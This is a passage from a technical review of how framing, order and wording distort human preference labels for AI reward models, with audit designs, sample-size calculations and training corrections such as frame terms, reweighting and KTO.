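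To encourage people to follow each rule, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues displayed the relevant number beside each drive, trained people to calculate and apply it, or changed only the wording of the question. They also tested whether training in one game carried over to another. The table shows how often people chose the drive that the rule favored.

| Change | People per group | Rule | Without the change | With the change |
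|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the number | 39 to 43 | Points so far | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Showing the number | 39 to 43 | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training | 10 | Points so far | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Training | 10 | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training, then a different game | 10 | Points so far | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| Training, then a different game | 10 | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Rewording | 9 | Points so far | 54.8% | 65.2% |
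| Rewording | 9 | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% |

Showing people the numbers had a large effect, even though nobody told them to use the numbers. This method cannot be used for text because it requires knowing the correct score of each response, and a developer who knew the scores would not need annotators.

Training also had a clear effect in the original game, but it roughly doubled the time the study took. The researchers therefore paid everyone in the training experiment, including the control group, $7.50, compared with $3.75 in the rewording experiment. Part of the effect may come from the wording, because trained participants answered a different question from the control group, such as which path had the highest score so far. In the new game, training in regret made no difference. Participants trained in regret found it harder to focus than those who had learned to count points, which suggests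 that the training tired them.

In the rewording experiment, the control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" shifted choices by about 10 percentage points toward judging paths by the score so far. Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had no clear effect, perhaps because people already tended to choose by regret.

Another experiment added tunnels that sent the vehicle to a random place. It reused the question about decision-making and introduced a new one, "Which path do you prefer to start with?" Neither question reliably moved people toward the rule it was meant to encourage, and the new one significantly moved them toward regret instead. Developers therefore can't assume that a new wording will have the effect they want.

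The experiments had few participants, and the statistical tests treated several hundred judgments from nine or ten people as independent. If one person's answers resemble each other, the results are less certain than the tests suggest. The researchers also replaced many participants who failed checks of attention or understanding. In the rewording experiment, they discarded data from 33 of 60 participants. In the first training experiment, they discarded data from 9 of 19 people in the control group but only 1 of 11 in the group trained in regret, so the remaining groups may have differed in more than their training.

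A more basic limit is that success was judged by how well people's choices fitted a chosen formula. On a scale from 1 to 7, people trained to count points so far rated their agreement with that rule at 4.2 on average, while those trained in regret rated their agreement with theirs at 6.3. Many had evidently learned to apply a rule they only partly accepted. In the original game, reward functions learned from the points-trained group's choices also performed relatively poorly, although those choices fitted the rule much better. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to a technical weakness of the rule. In the game without tunnels, rewording the question did lead to better reward functions for both rules.

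The two rules differ mainly in tasks with several steps, so these wordings may matter little for single responses to a prompt. Rewording is still the easiest of the three changes to try on text. A developer could compare "Which response would you act on?" with "Which response is better written?", but would first have to decide which judgment the reward model should learn.

In the table below, "inferred" means the case for using a remedy with annotators comes from economics, not from a test on annotators.

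| Remedy | Evidence in economics | Evidence in annotation |
|---|---|---|
| Payment rule that rewards honesty | Moderate: sound in theory, but a gap can remain when people lack training | Inferred; impractical for text that annotators have already read |
| Training and practice | Mixed: no gap for mugs in two studies, a gap for lotteries and one failed replication | Weak: large shifts in a simple game, toward a rule the researchers chose |
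| Experience | Moderate: traders show less of the effect, for reasons still in dispute | Inferred |
| Consequentiality | Weak to moderate: ratios near 1 in one survey, among people who chose their own beliefs | Indirect: people may change their judgments when they think they are training AI |
| Single yes-or-no question | Strong in theory, but the data are noisy | Comparisons already use a binary choice; inferred for questions about money |
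| Warning about hypothetical bias | Mixed: works for some groups and not others | Inferred |
| Certainty follow-up | Weak to moderate: the right cutoff depends on real payments | Inferred; recoding unsure answers does not carry over |
| Showing the underlying numbers | Not applicable | Moderate in a simple game; unusable for text |
| Rewording the question | Strong evidence that wording changes prices; weaker evidence on which wording is right | Weak to moderate: a shift toward one of two rules in a simple game, and an unintended shift in another |

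## Checking collected data for framing effects

A new wording can have effects that nobody intended, so a developer can't tell from the form alone whether it is neutral. To find out, the developer has to vary the form and compare the answers. The developer has to plan this before collection starts, because a dataset in which every pair appeared once, on one form, can't be used to tell how annotators would have answered on another form. Anyone who receives such a dataset and wants to check would have to pay annotators to judge part of it again.

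The basic method is counterbalancing, or showing each item equally often in each frame or order so that the developer can estimate the frame's effect. To audit for the effects described earlier, the developer repeats some comparisons later, swaps the order of the responses, rewords the question, and marks each response in turn as the current one.

### Repeating comparisons

Having people judge the same pairs twice with the same form shows how stable their answers are. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, the ten people who judged pairs again after three days chose the same response in 51 of 75 cases, or 68 percent.

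If annotators judge each pair twice on a form that forces a choice, guessing would produce the same answer both times in 50 percent of pairs. A rate of 68 percent could arise in two ways. Annotators might lean toward one response in every pair and choose it 80 percent of the time, which gives 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Or they might have firm preferences in 36 percent of pairs and guess in the rest, which gives 0.36 + 0.64/2 = 0.68. Asking a third time would not distinguish these explanations, because both predict three identical answers in 52 percent of pairs.

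Repeating a comparison also can't reveal a bias that is the same both times, so an annotator who always picks the longer response will look perfectly reliable.

In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) recommend repeating 5 to 8 percent of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items in between and in a different session if possible. In their example, repeating 5 percent of 10,000 judgments at 50 cents each adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. They consider 15 to 20 repeats enough to assess one annotator, but this seems too few. Someone who gives the same answer on 14 of 20 repeats could have a true consistency rate from 48 to 85 percent, which includes the rate expected from guessing. Repeats are therefore better suited to measuring consistency across a whole dataset than to deciding which annotators to exclude.

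### Swapping the order

An annotator who always picks the left-hand response would repeat every choice in the first check but reverse every choice when the responses are swapped. *PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of AI responses in several languages, duplicated 10 percent of the comparisons with the responses swapped, and human annotators gave the same verdict more than 90 percent of the time.

When an annotator's choice changes, the cause may be the order or ordinary instability. Some repeats should keep the original order so that the two causes can be separated. If annotators repeat 80 percent of their choices in the same order and 70 percent in the swapped order, the 10-point difference is due to order.

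Random placement gives a second measure, the share of wins for each position. Kirk and colleagues placed four models in random order, so each position should have won 25 percent of the time. The last position won 28.6 percent, and the others won between 23 and 24 percent. When GPT-4o played the same participants in simulated conversations, it ranked the model in the first position best in 44.9 percent of trials and the model in the last position best in 7.2 percent, so a developer can't use simulated annotators for this check. The shares are also worth calculating for each annotator.

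A few pairs can contain the same text twice. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), which collected ratings of how similar two responses are, used such pairs to check whether annotators recognized identical texts. On a preference form, these pairs would measure position bias directly, as the identical stockings did in Nisbett and Wilson's experiment, though annotators who notice that the texts are identical may answer differently.

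### Rewording the question

The third check is to give different annotators different wordings of the same question. Writing equivalent wordings is harder than it sounds. Ghafouri and colleagues accept "Is this response helpful?" and "Does this response assist the user effectively?" as equivalent. They reject "Is this response accurate?" and "Is this response accurate and complete?" because the second question adds completeness as a criterion.

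If the answers differ, the developer learns that the wording matters, but not which version is better or whether the two meant the same thing to annotators. If the answers agree, the two wordings may still share a fault. None of the checks, including this one, will expose an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" when the developer meant "practical", because that annotator's answers are consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest interviewing annotators about how they understand the criteria.

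### Marking each response as current

The last check needs three versions of each pair: one with no mark, one with A marked as the current response, and one with B marked. Comparing the two marked versions shows whether the mark affects the choice. Comparing each of them with the unmarked version shows whether the effect is the same in both directions, which loss aversion would not generally predict. The sample should include pairs in which each response has some advantage, since the effect may not show up when one response is obviously better.

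No known study has tested such marks on annotators. The nearest parallel in design is *LLMAdBench* (2026), in which people compared ways of placing advertisements in AI responses. They judged the same comparisons with and without a label, on an otherwise identical form, so any difference in their answers could be attributed to the label.

The researchers also repeatedly split each set of answers into random halves and checked whether the halves agreed. Agreement was very high, at 0.975 with the label and 0.966 without it. The results are therefore reproducible within each condition, but this doesn't show that either form is neutral. A label that pushes everyone toward response A does so in both halves, so the halves still agree. A developer who reports only this kind of reliability could miss a large framing effect.

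### How many comparisons an audit needs

Suppose A wins 50 percent of comparisons in one frame and 55 percent in the other, a difference of 0.20 in Bradley–Terry scores. The number of independent comparisons needed in each frame is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two shares. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting the shift if it is real. With shares of 0.50 and 0.55:

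n = 7.84 × (0.25 + 0.2475) / 0.0025 ≈ 1,560

The number rises steeply as the shift gets smaller:

| Share for A in the two frames | Comparisons needed in each frame |
|---|---|
| 50% and 60% | about 385 |
| 50% and 55% | about 1,560 |
| 50% and 52% | about 9,800 |

Testing the two marked versions against each other requires fewer comparisons than testing one of them against the unmarked version. If a mark moves the share by 5 points in either direction, the two marked versions differ by 10 points (55 percent against 45), and about 390 comparisons for each version are enough to detect the difference.

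These figures assume that the comparisons are independent, but they rarely are, because one annotator's answers tend to resemble each other. If each annotator gives m answers in one frame, and any two answers from the same annotator have correlation ρ, the required number of comparisons grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 100 answers per annotator and a correlation of only 0.02, the factor is 2.98, and the required number rises from 1,560 to about 4,650.

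Each extra answer from the same annotator adds less information. With a correlation of 0.02 between answers from the same person, ten annotators can provide no more information than 10/0.02 = 500 independent comparisons, however many answers they give. Detecting the 5-point shift would take at least 32 annotators in each frame. Giving every annotator both frames, on different pairs, reduces the problem because a person's general leanings affect both frames equally, but people may still differ in how strongly they react to the frame.

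A result that isn't statistically significant does not prove that the form is neutral, especially in a small audit. The size of the shift and its margin of error are more informative than a pass or a fail. If the four checks are independent and each uses a 5 percent significance level, there is a 19 percent chance of at least one false alarm when none of the effects exists.

### Four kinds of answer

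Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should ask whether annotators' answers are preferences at all before deciding how to combine them. They distinguish four kinds:

- **Non-attitudes** come from people who have no preference and answer only because the form asks.
- **Constructed preferences** are judgments that people assemble on the spot from whatever stands out.
- **Measurement artifacts** result from confusion or inattention.
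- **Genuine preferences** reflect what people value, even if their views are not fully settled.

They would discard the non-attitudes, improve the questions that produce constructed preferences, repair the task when it produces artifacts, and train on the genuine preferences. To tell these apart, they propose testing whether a person's answers are consistent over time and across wordings, orders, and items that involve the same value. They read instability over time as a sign of non-attitudes and sensitivity to wording as a sign of constructed preferences.

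Ghafouri and colleagues first applied this to PRISM, a dataset described in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield et al., 2024). In it, 1,500 people talked with AI models and rated the responses on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as a score from 1 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 cases in which one person had rated two very similar items, and in 136 of them (19.9 percent) the scores differed by at least 15 points. But only 65 of the 136 involved an identical prompt and response, and people may have good reason to score different responses differently.

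In 44 of the 65 cases, the same model had also written both responses. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of these 44 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. One person had scored the same polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. The classification covers only inconsistent answers, so it doesn't show how common non-attitudes are in the whole dataset. The setting may also explain some of the differences, because PRISM participants saw up to four responses at once, and a plain greeting might look much worse beside a warmer one than beside a broken one.

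The second dataset is from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people each rated the same 150 prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues selected seven pairs of similar prompts and report that 240 of 673 pairs of ratings (35.7 percent) differed by at least 15 points. But they judged that one prompt was actually more harmful than the other in four of the seven pairs. In 106 of the 240 cases, the annotator had rated the more harmful prompt higher, which Ghafouri and colleagues count as consistent in their later analysis.

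The three pairs that made the same request in different words are better evidence. In 16.7 percent of cases, the two ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a rewording of it. Inattention could explain some of these answers, though Ghafouri and colleagues doubt that it explains most of them.

### What removing inconsistent annotators does

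Ghafouri and colleagues also calculated an inconsistency ratio for each annotator in PluriHarms. They grouped the prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and divided the variance of a person's ratings within a theme by the average variance of random sets of the same number of that person's ratings. Suppose someone rates five prompts on one theme 70, 75, 80, 85 and 90, which gives a variance of 62.5. If random sets of five have an average variance of 625, the ratio is 0.1, and the person counts as very consistent. A ratio near 1 means the ratings vary about as much within the theme as across all themes.

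This ratio doesn't measure whether people would give the same answer again, because nobody rated a prompt twice. It can also be worse for careful raters. PluriHarms deliberately includes both mild and severe prompts, so someone who distinguishes between them within a theme gets a higher ratio than someone who rates every prompt on that theme 90.

Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five annotators per prompt and took a majority vote on whether the harm rating exceeded 50. Compared with draws from all annotators, removing the less consistent half changed the verdict for 17 of the 150 prompts, or 11.3 percent. Using only the less consistent half changed it for 11. The paper reports that removing the most inconsistent annotators flips the verdict for 18.6 percent of prompts, but this figure appears to be the sum of the two changes, 28 out of 150.

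Even that figure would probably be lower in ordinary data, because Li, Mire and colleagues chose mostly borderline prompts, whose verdicts change easily. The more consistent half rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average, so removing the others to reduce noise also makes the verdicts stricter. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether such filtering produces better reward models.

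They also discuss the objection that variable answers may reflect real but weak preferences. If someone chooses A over B in 75 percent of contexts, that is a measurable preference, and training on it can be defended. They agree that this interpretation is often right, but say it doesn't cover people who have no preference, or answers that vary systematically with wording or order.

For pairwise comparisons, the second objection is more serious. If annotators with no preference choose at random, the Bradley–Terry model gives the two responses nearly equal scores, which is reasonable. Mixing such guesses with real preferences shrinks the differences in scores but doesn't reverse them. But a form that steers undecided annotators toward the same response creates a difference where none exists, and collecting more answers on that form only makes the false difference look more certain.

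### What unnoticed swaps show

The annotators in Wu's choice-blindness experiment missed 91 percent of the 200 swaps between the response they had chosen and the one they had rejected. Noticing a swap is a different task from choosing well, so this result doesn't show that their choices were arbitrary. An annotator could have chosen for a good reason and still trusted a page that showed the other response as their choice.

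The explanations support this reading. In 34.5 percent of the trials, annotators missed the swap but gave reasons that matched the response they had originally picked. In 21 percent, the reasons matched the swapped text, and in 35.5 percent they were too vague to match either. Many annotators evidently remembered something of why they chose. Wu would have had to show the same pairs again to find out whether the choices were arbitrary, and the paper leaves that to future work. The 91 percent is also not an error rate for preference data, since an ordinary form records the choice before any swap could happen.

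### Why accuracy can hide bad labels

Wu separately tested how much wrong labels harm reward models. Wu randomly reversed between 10 and 50 percent of the labels in HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset with 160,800 training pairs, then trained two kinds of reward model on the altered data. One was based on DeBERTa, a small language model with 86 million parameters, and the other on Gemma, which has 2 billion.

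The reward margin is the average difference between the scores of the chosen and the rejected response. It fell by half when about 16 percent of the labels were wrong with DeBERTa, and when about 33 percent were wrong with Gemma. Accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the chosen response gets the higher score, fell only slightly. With DeBERTa, it dropped by 0.9 percentage points when 10 percent of the labels were wrong and by 4.5 points when 30 percent were.

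Randomly reversed labels can shrink the score difference in a Bradley–Terry model without changing its accuracy. Suppose response A should win 90 percent of the time, which corresponds to a score difference of 2.20. If 16 percent of the labels are reversed at random, A's recorded share is 0.9 × 0.84 + 0.1 × 0.16, or 77 percent, and the difference falls to 1.22. The difference has nearly halved, but A is still ahead, and accuracy depends only on which response is ahead.

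In Wu's experiment, wrong labels changed the rankings as well as shrinking the margins. Smaller margins alone would be harmless if every difference shrank in proportion. The model trained with 10 percent wrong labels ranked 11 percent of test pairs in the opposite order from a model trained on the original labels. Some of these reversals may be ordinary variation between training runs. Accuracy barely fell because newly correct rankings offset many of the new errors.

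Wu also had the reward models pick the best of up to 64 responses and scored the picks with the model trained on the original labels. The benefit of choosing among more responses shrank as the share of reversed labels grew, and it vanished at 50 percent. But even the model trained with half its labels reversed gave its own picks higher scores as the number of candidates grew, so a developer who watched only those scores would have seen steady improvement.

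Errors on close pairs did the most harm. When Wu reversed the 30 percent of labels on the clearest pairs, most of the signal remained, but reversing the 30 percent on the closest pairs removed nearly all of it. DeBERTa's ranking changed on 23 percent of test pairs in the first case and 40 percent in the second. Wu attributes this to reward models learning mostly from close pairs. A correct label moves the scores in proportion to 0.5 when the two responses score equally, but only 0.05 when the chosen response already scores 3 points higher. The model soon learns little from obvious pairs and picks up finer distinctions from close ones, so reversing the labels on close pairs trains it to get those distinctions backwards.

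This can't be the whole explanation, because a wrong label on an obvious pair shifts the scores in proportion to 0.95. Perhaps correct labels on other obvious pairs outweigh the wrong one, but Wu did not test this.

Framing is a particular concern here because it changes the most choices on close pairs. Wu's test reversed every label on the closest pairs. Ordinary indecision should do less damage than that, since annotators who guess still choose the better response about half the time. A form that consistently favored the worse response in close pairs would be closer to Wu's test.

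### What a dataset's documentation should report

Since accuracy can look normal when many labels are wrong, users of a dataset need numbers from the collection itself:

- the exact question, instructions and answer options, anything the form revealed about either response, and the number of comparisons in each frame and order
- the number of annotators, how many labels each contributed, and how many people judged each pair
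- the share of choices that stayed the same on repeats, separately for the same and the swapped order, with the delay and the number of repeats
- the share of choices that went to the first response when the order was random
- the shift caused by each change of wording and each mark, with a margin of error that allows for several answers from the same person
- the number of answers and annotators removed, the rule for removing them, and the main results before and after

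The last item matters because filtering can make the data look more reliable than the annotators were. Wang and colleagues report agreement of 0.489 for the raw preferences, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They then kept only the three most similar answers for each task and dropped tasks where even those three differed widely, which raised agreement to 0.843. Removing the pairs with no clear winner raised it to 0.878. Removing disagreement necessarily raises agreement, so only the first figure describes how well the annotators agreed. Publishing all three, as Wang and colleagues did, lets users see how much of the final figure comes from filtering.

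## Correcting for framing effects when the reward model is trained

If an audit finds that marking a response as the current one changes annotators' choices, the simplest remedy is to collect the comparisons again with neither response marked. But that costs money, and some frames, such as the order of the two responses, can't be removed. In these cases, a developer can try to correct for the frame during training.

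### Recording the frame and estimating its effect

Sports statisticians have a similar problem, because teams win more often at home than their strength alone would explain. *Inference in a generalized Bradley-Terry model for paired comparisons with covariates* (2025) describes the usual solution, which adds a home-advantage term to the difference in strength, and extends it to other recorded circumstances. For annotation, the formula becomes:

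P(A chosen) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B) + b × m)))

Here m is 1 if the form marked A as current, −1 if it marked B, and 0 if it marked neither. The developer estimates b along with the scores during training, then uses only the scores.

In the earlier example, A was 3 points better than B on accuracy and 2 points worse on brevity, with λ = 2. The difference in scores was 1 with no mark, 4 with A marked and −1 with B marked. If the developer has labels from both marked versions, the estimate is the average of 4 and −1, which is 1.5, and b is 2.5.

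The average is larger than the unmarked difference, but proportional to it. With a and d again standing for the sums of A's advantages and disadvantages:

[(λa − d) + (a − λd)] / 2 = (1 + λ)/2 × (a − d)

When λ is 2, every difference is multiplied by 1.5, so their order and relative sizes stay the same. This holds only if λ is the same throughout. If λ were 1 for accuracy and 3 for brevity, the average would be 3 − 4 = −1, and A would fall behind.

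Showing each mark equally often is not enough if the developer ignores the marks in training. Annotators choose A 98.2 percent of the time when A is marked and 26.9 percent of the time when B is marked, which averages to 62.5 percent. The Bradley–Terry formula converts that average into a difference of only 0.51.

This shrinkage is harmful because it affects some pairs more than others. The next table adds a second pair, in which A is 1 point more accurate and equally brief. The last three rows show what training would estimate from many labels, half of them with each mark.

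| Score difference, A minus B | A is +3 on accuracy, −2 on brevity | A is +1 on accuracy, equally brief |
|---|---|---|
| Neither marked | 1 | 1 |
| A marked | 4 | 2 |
| B marked | −1 | 1 |
| Estimate without a frame term | 0.51 | 1.42 |
| Estimate with one frame term for both pairs | 0.78 | 1.98 |
| Estimate with a frame term for each pair | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Without a frame term, the second pair's difference looks nearly three times as large as the first's, although the two are equal when neither response is marked. Adding a single frame term barely helps, because the mark shifts the first pair by 2.5 in each direction and the second by only 0.5. In general, the shift is (λ − 1)(a + d)/2, so it grows with the total amount by which the responses differ.

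Estimating a separate term for each pair requires many labels per pair, which developers rarely have. They could instead train the reward model to predict the size of the shift from the two texts, but no known study has tried this with marked responses.

*Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects* (2025) criticizes standard models on similar grounds, since strong chess players may make better use of the white pieces than weak ones. Sometimes the simplification does little harm. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) fitted one position term to an AI judge's choices, then allowed a different term for each feature being judged. The position effects differed significantly between features, but the median change in a score was only 1 percent of the spread in scores. This result is reassuring about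 order effects, but the study did not test a shift that depends on how much the two items differ.

### Why one frame is not enough

Now suppose that every form marked B as current. Annotators choose A 27 percent of the time, which gives a difference of −1. Several explanations fit this equally well:

| Effect of the mark | Difference in quality, A minus B | Predicted share for A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 27% |
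| 1 | 0 | 27% |
| 2.5 | 1.5 | 27% |

Collecting more labels with the same form would make the 27 percent figure more precise, but it wouldn't help the developer tell which row is correct. For that, the developer needs labels from another frame, or an outside estimate of the mark's effect on similar pairs and annotators.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves a more general result. It models a person as a reward function, which describes what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions. Any behavior is compatible with any reward function, given a suitable planner. Someone who picks A might want A and choose well, or want B and always choose badly. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve this, because the explanation with the opposite wants is about as simple. Separating wants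 from biases therefore requires assumptions that can't come from observation alone.

A second frame reduces the assumptions needed but doesn't eliminate them. De Borger and Fosgerau (2008), in *Discrete choices and the trade-off between money and time*, used four frames to survey more than 2,000 people about car travel. Participants chose between trips that differed in time and cost from one they had recently made. They chose whether to pay for a faster trip, whether to accept a slower trip to save money, between two gains, or between two losses. People's selling price for time was about four times their buying price.

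De Borger and Fosgerau's model recovers a "reference-free" value of time from such answers. In the model's simplest version, this value is the geometric mean of the buying and selling prices. If someone would pay $5 to save an hour and accept $20 to lose one, the value is √(5 × 20) = $10. If the same person also values saving an hour as much as saving $8, and minds losing an hour as much as losing $12.50, the geometric mean of those figures is also $10.

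But the answer of $10 depends on assuming that people underweight gains as much as they overweight losses. If gains instead count at face value, while losses of time count 2.5 times as much and losses of money 1.6 times as much, an hour worth $8 produces the same four prices. De Borger and Fosgerau acknowledge that their symmetry assumption is essential. It matters in practice because their participants were more averse to losing time than to losing money.

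### Giving suspect labels less weight

Another approach leaves the frame out of the formula and reduces the influence of labels that look biased. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, had a language model estimate the probability, D, that a given choice reflects a cognitive bias. They turned this into a weight:

weight = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

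The threshold θ is the value of D at which the weight is one half, and k sets how sharply the weight falls around θ. With k = 10 and θ = 0.5, a label with D = 0.2 gets a weight of 0.95, and one with D = 0.8 gets 0.05. The weight multiplies the score difference in the Bradley–Terry formula, so a label with a weight near zero has almost no effect on training. For their larger dataset, Horter and colleagues used k = 30 and θ = 0.40, which is close to either keeping each label in full or discarding it.

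They tested the method on two sets of multiple-choice questions designed to trigger biases. BRU has 205 questions covering 8 biases, and CogBias has about 29,000 covering 29. One well-known example describes Linda, a former student activist, and asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Many people pick the second answer, which can't be more likely because it is a special case of the first.

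Horter and colleagues paired each correct answer with a biased one and generated labels in fixed ratios, without annotators. They trained reward models on these labels, then used the reward models to train language models. The table gives the share of correct answers on CogBias.

| Correct to biased labels | All labels weighted equally | Suspect labels given less weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
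| 1:3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 1:5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

Before this training, the language model answered 42.4 percent of questions correctly. At a ratio of 1:3, the model learned the biased answers almost perfectly under ordinary training, while the weighted version improved on its starting point. On BRU, the weighted version scored 49.2 percent and the equally weighted version about 10 percent, but the test had only 21 questions.

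The improvement depended on whether the judging model could recognize the bias. For the 21 bias types where its accuracy exceeded 85 percent, the share of correct answers rose by more than 80 percentage points. For the four types where its accuracy was below 55 percent, the share rose by at most 1 point. Much of the correction therefore comes from the judging model's knowledge of which answer is right, and most requests to a chatbot have no right answer.

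The weights also have to distinguish between labels on the same question. On BRU, weights based only on whether a question was likely to trigger a bias gave 9.4 percent correct answers, while weights based on the chosen response gave 54.6 percent. Likewise, knowing that a form marked one response as current would not be enough to identify which labels to doubt.

The example with B marked shows how weighting preference labels can go wrong. If the judging model gives every label a weight of 0.5, the estimated difference is −2 instead of −1, because lower weights imply noisier annotators, who would need a larger real difference to produce the same 27 percent. If it gives choices of B a weight of 0.05 and choices of A a weight of 0.95, the estimated difference is about 2.7. The difference without the mark was 1, so reducing all the weights equally makes the error worse, and reducing mainly the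 weight on choices of B overcorrects.

Reweighting is thus better suited to biases that affect some labels and produce recognizable mistakes. It can't reverse a shift that all the labels share. As the label-corruption experiments showed, a reward model's accuracy may also give little warning that many labels are wrong.

Some biases favor a quality that a developer can name, such as agreement with the user's opinions. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) builds rewards from explicit criteria, so a developer can see and change how much an unwanted quality contributes to the reward. This approach would help with the effect of a mark on the form only if marked responses shared some recognizable feature, because the mark itself is not a quality of either text.

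### Why KTO does not remove loss aversion

One well-known training method uses loss aversion for a different purpose. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, based Kahneman–Tversky Optimization on prospect theory, the account of decision-making in which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky introduced loss aversion. That theory gives an outcome z the following value relative to a reference point z₀:

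v(z) = (z − z₀)^α for gains

v(z) = −λ(z₀ − z)^α for losses

In experiments with gambles, Tversky and Kahneman estimated a median α of 0.88 and a median λ of 2.25. With these estimates, a $100 gain has a value of about 58 and a $100 loss has a value of about −129.

KTO applies a similar function to a language model's responses. It needs no comparisons, only a label of "desirable" or "undesirable" for each response. The outcome, r, is the logarithm of how many times likelier the response has become since training began. If training has doubled its probability, r is ln 2, or 0.69. With S for the S-shaped logistic function, the value is:

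desirable response: λ_D × S(β(r − z₀))

undesirable response: λ_U × S(β(z₀ − r))

Training raises these values by making desirable responses more likely and undesirable ones less likely. β controls how quickly the value levels off. In theory, the reference point z₀ is the average of r over the responses the model now produces. In practice, KTO estimates it by pairing prompts with responses to other prompts. If training made responses more likely indiscriminately, z₀ would also rise and cancel the benefit.

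This reference point depends on the language model during training, not on what an annotator regarded as the current answer. If annotators call a response undesirable because it departs from a marked one, KTO trains the model to avoid it. KTO largely ignores examples whose r is far from z₀, which can limit the damage from some wrong labels, but it may also ignore correct labels that are hard to learn.

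By default, KTO isn't loss-averse, because λ_D and λ_U, the weights on desirable and undesirable examples, are both 1. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend giving desirable examples between 1 and 1.5 times the total weight of undesirable ones, regardless of how many there are of each. In one test, halving λ_D, so that undesirable responses counted twice as much as desirable ones, lowered the score on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, from 53.5 to 47.0 percent. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that most benchmarks reward good answers more than they penalize bad ones, and that the opposite weighting may suit tasks such as preventing toxic language.

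In 2024, KTO matched or beat DPO, which trains directly on comparisons, in models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. Later results are less favorable. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) compared the two on GSM8K under the same conditions. KTO scored slightly higher than DPO in a model with 1.5 billion parameters (51.2 percent against 49.1) but lower in one with 7 billion (80.2 against 83.9). None of the DPO variants Li tested, including KTO, was significantly better than DPO. Li's experiments used math answers generated by the models themselves, so they are weak evidence about training on human preferences.

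Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025), in *Humanline*, found that KTO and DPO performed worse when trained on a fixed dataset than when the model kept generating new responses for scoring. They borrowed another part of prospect theory, its account of how people misjudge probabilities, and their modified methods closed the gap. They acknowledge that there is no guarantee the theory applies to generated text. The KTO paper had already called its value function "almost certainly different" from how people judge text. Good benchmark scores can show that such a function is useful for training, but not that annotators are loss-averse or that the training corrects for loss aversion.

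### Whether loss aversion is an error

All these corrections require the developer to know what the corrected preferences should be. Horter and colleagues treat the choice a person would make without the bias as the true preference, and they acknowledge that overriding people's actual choices risks being paternalistic. Their case is strongest for questions like the one about Linda, where logic settles the answer, and weaker for loss aversion, because disliking a loss more than one likes an equal gain is not a mistake in logic.

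Economists also have not settled whether loss aversion is a bias or a genuine preference. In *The Welfare Economics of Reference Dependence*, Reck and Seibold (2023) therefore make the answer an explicit assumption and examine how their results depend on it. Many Germans retire exactly at the official normal retirement age, which seems to serve as a reference point. In Reck and Seibold's simple model of loss aversion, raising that age by a year improves welfare under either assumption. Large pension rewards for retiring later can be justified if loss aversion leads people to retire too early by mistake, but they can reduce welfare if it reflects what people want.

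A developer could examine preference data in the same way. The judgment affects which response wins only in pairs where the winner depends on the mark, as in the accuracy and brevity example.

Developers have little reason to count a loss that exists only on the annotation form. But users who rely on an assistant's short answers may really mind losing them, just as someone who asks for investment advice may care more about losing $1,000 than about gaining the same amount. Removing loss aversion from those judgments would change what the assistant is trained to value. Developers can use labels from both frames to see how much the losses weigh in people's choices, but they still have to decide whether the losses should weigh that much in the reward.
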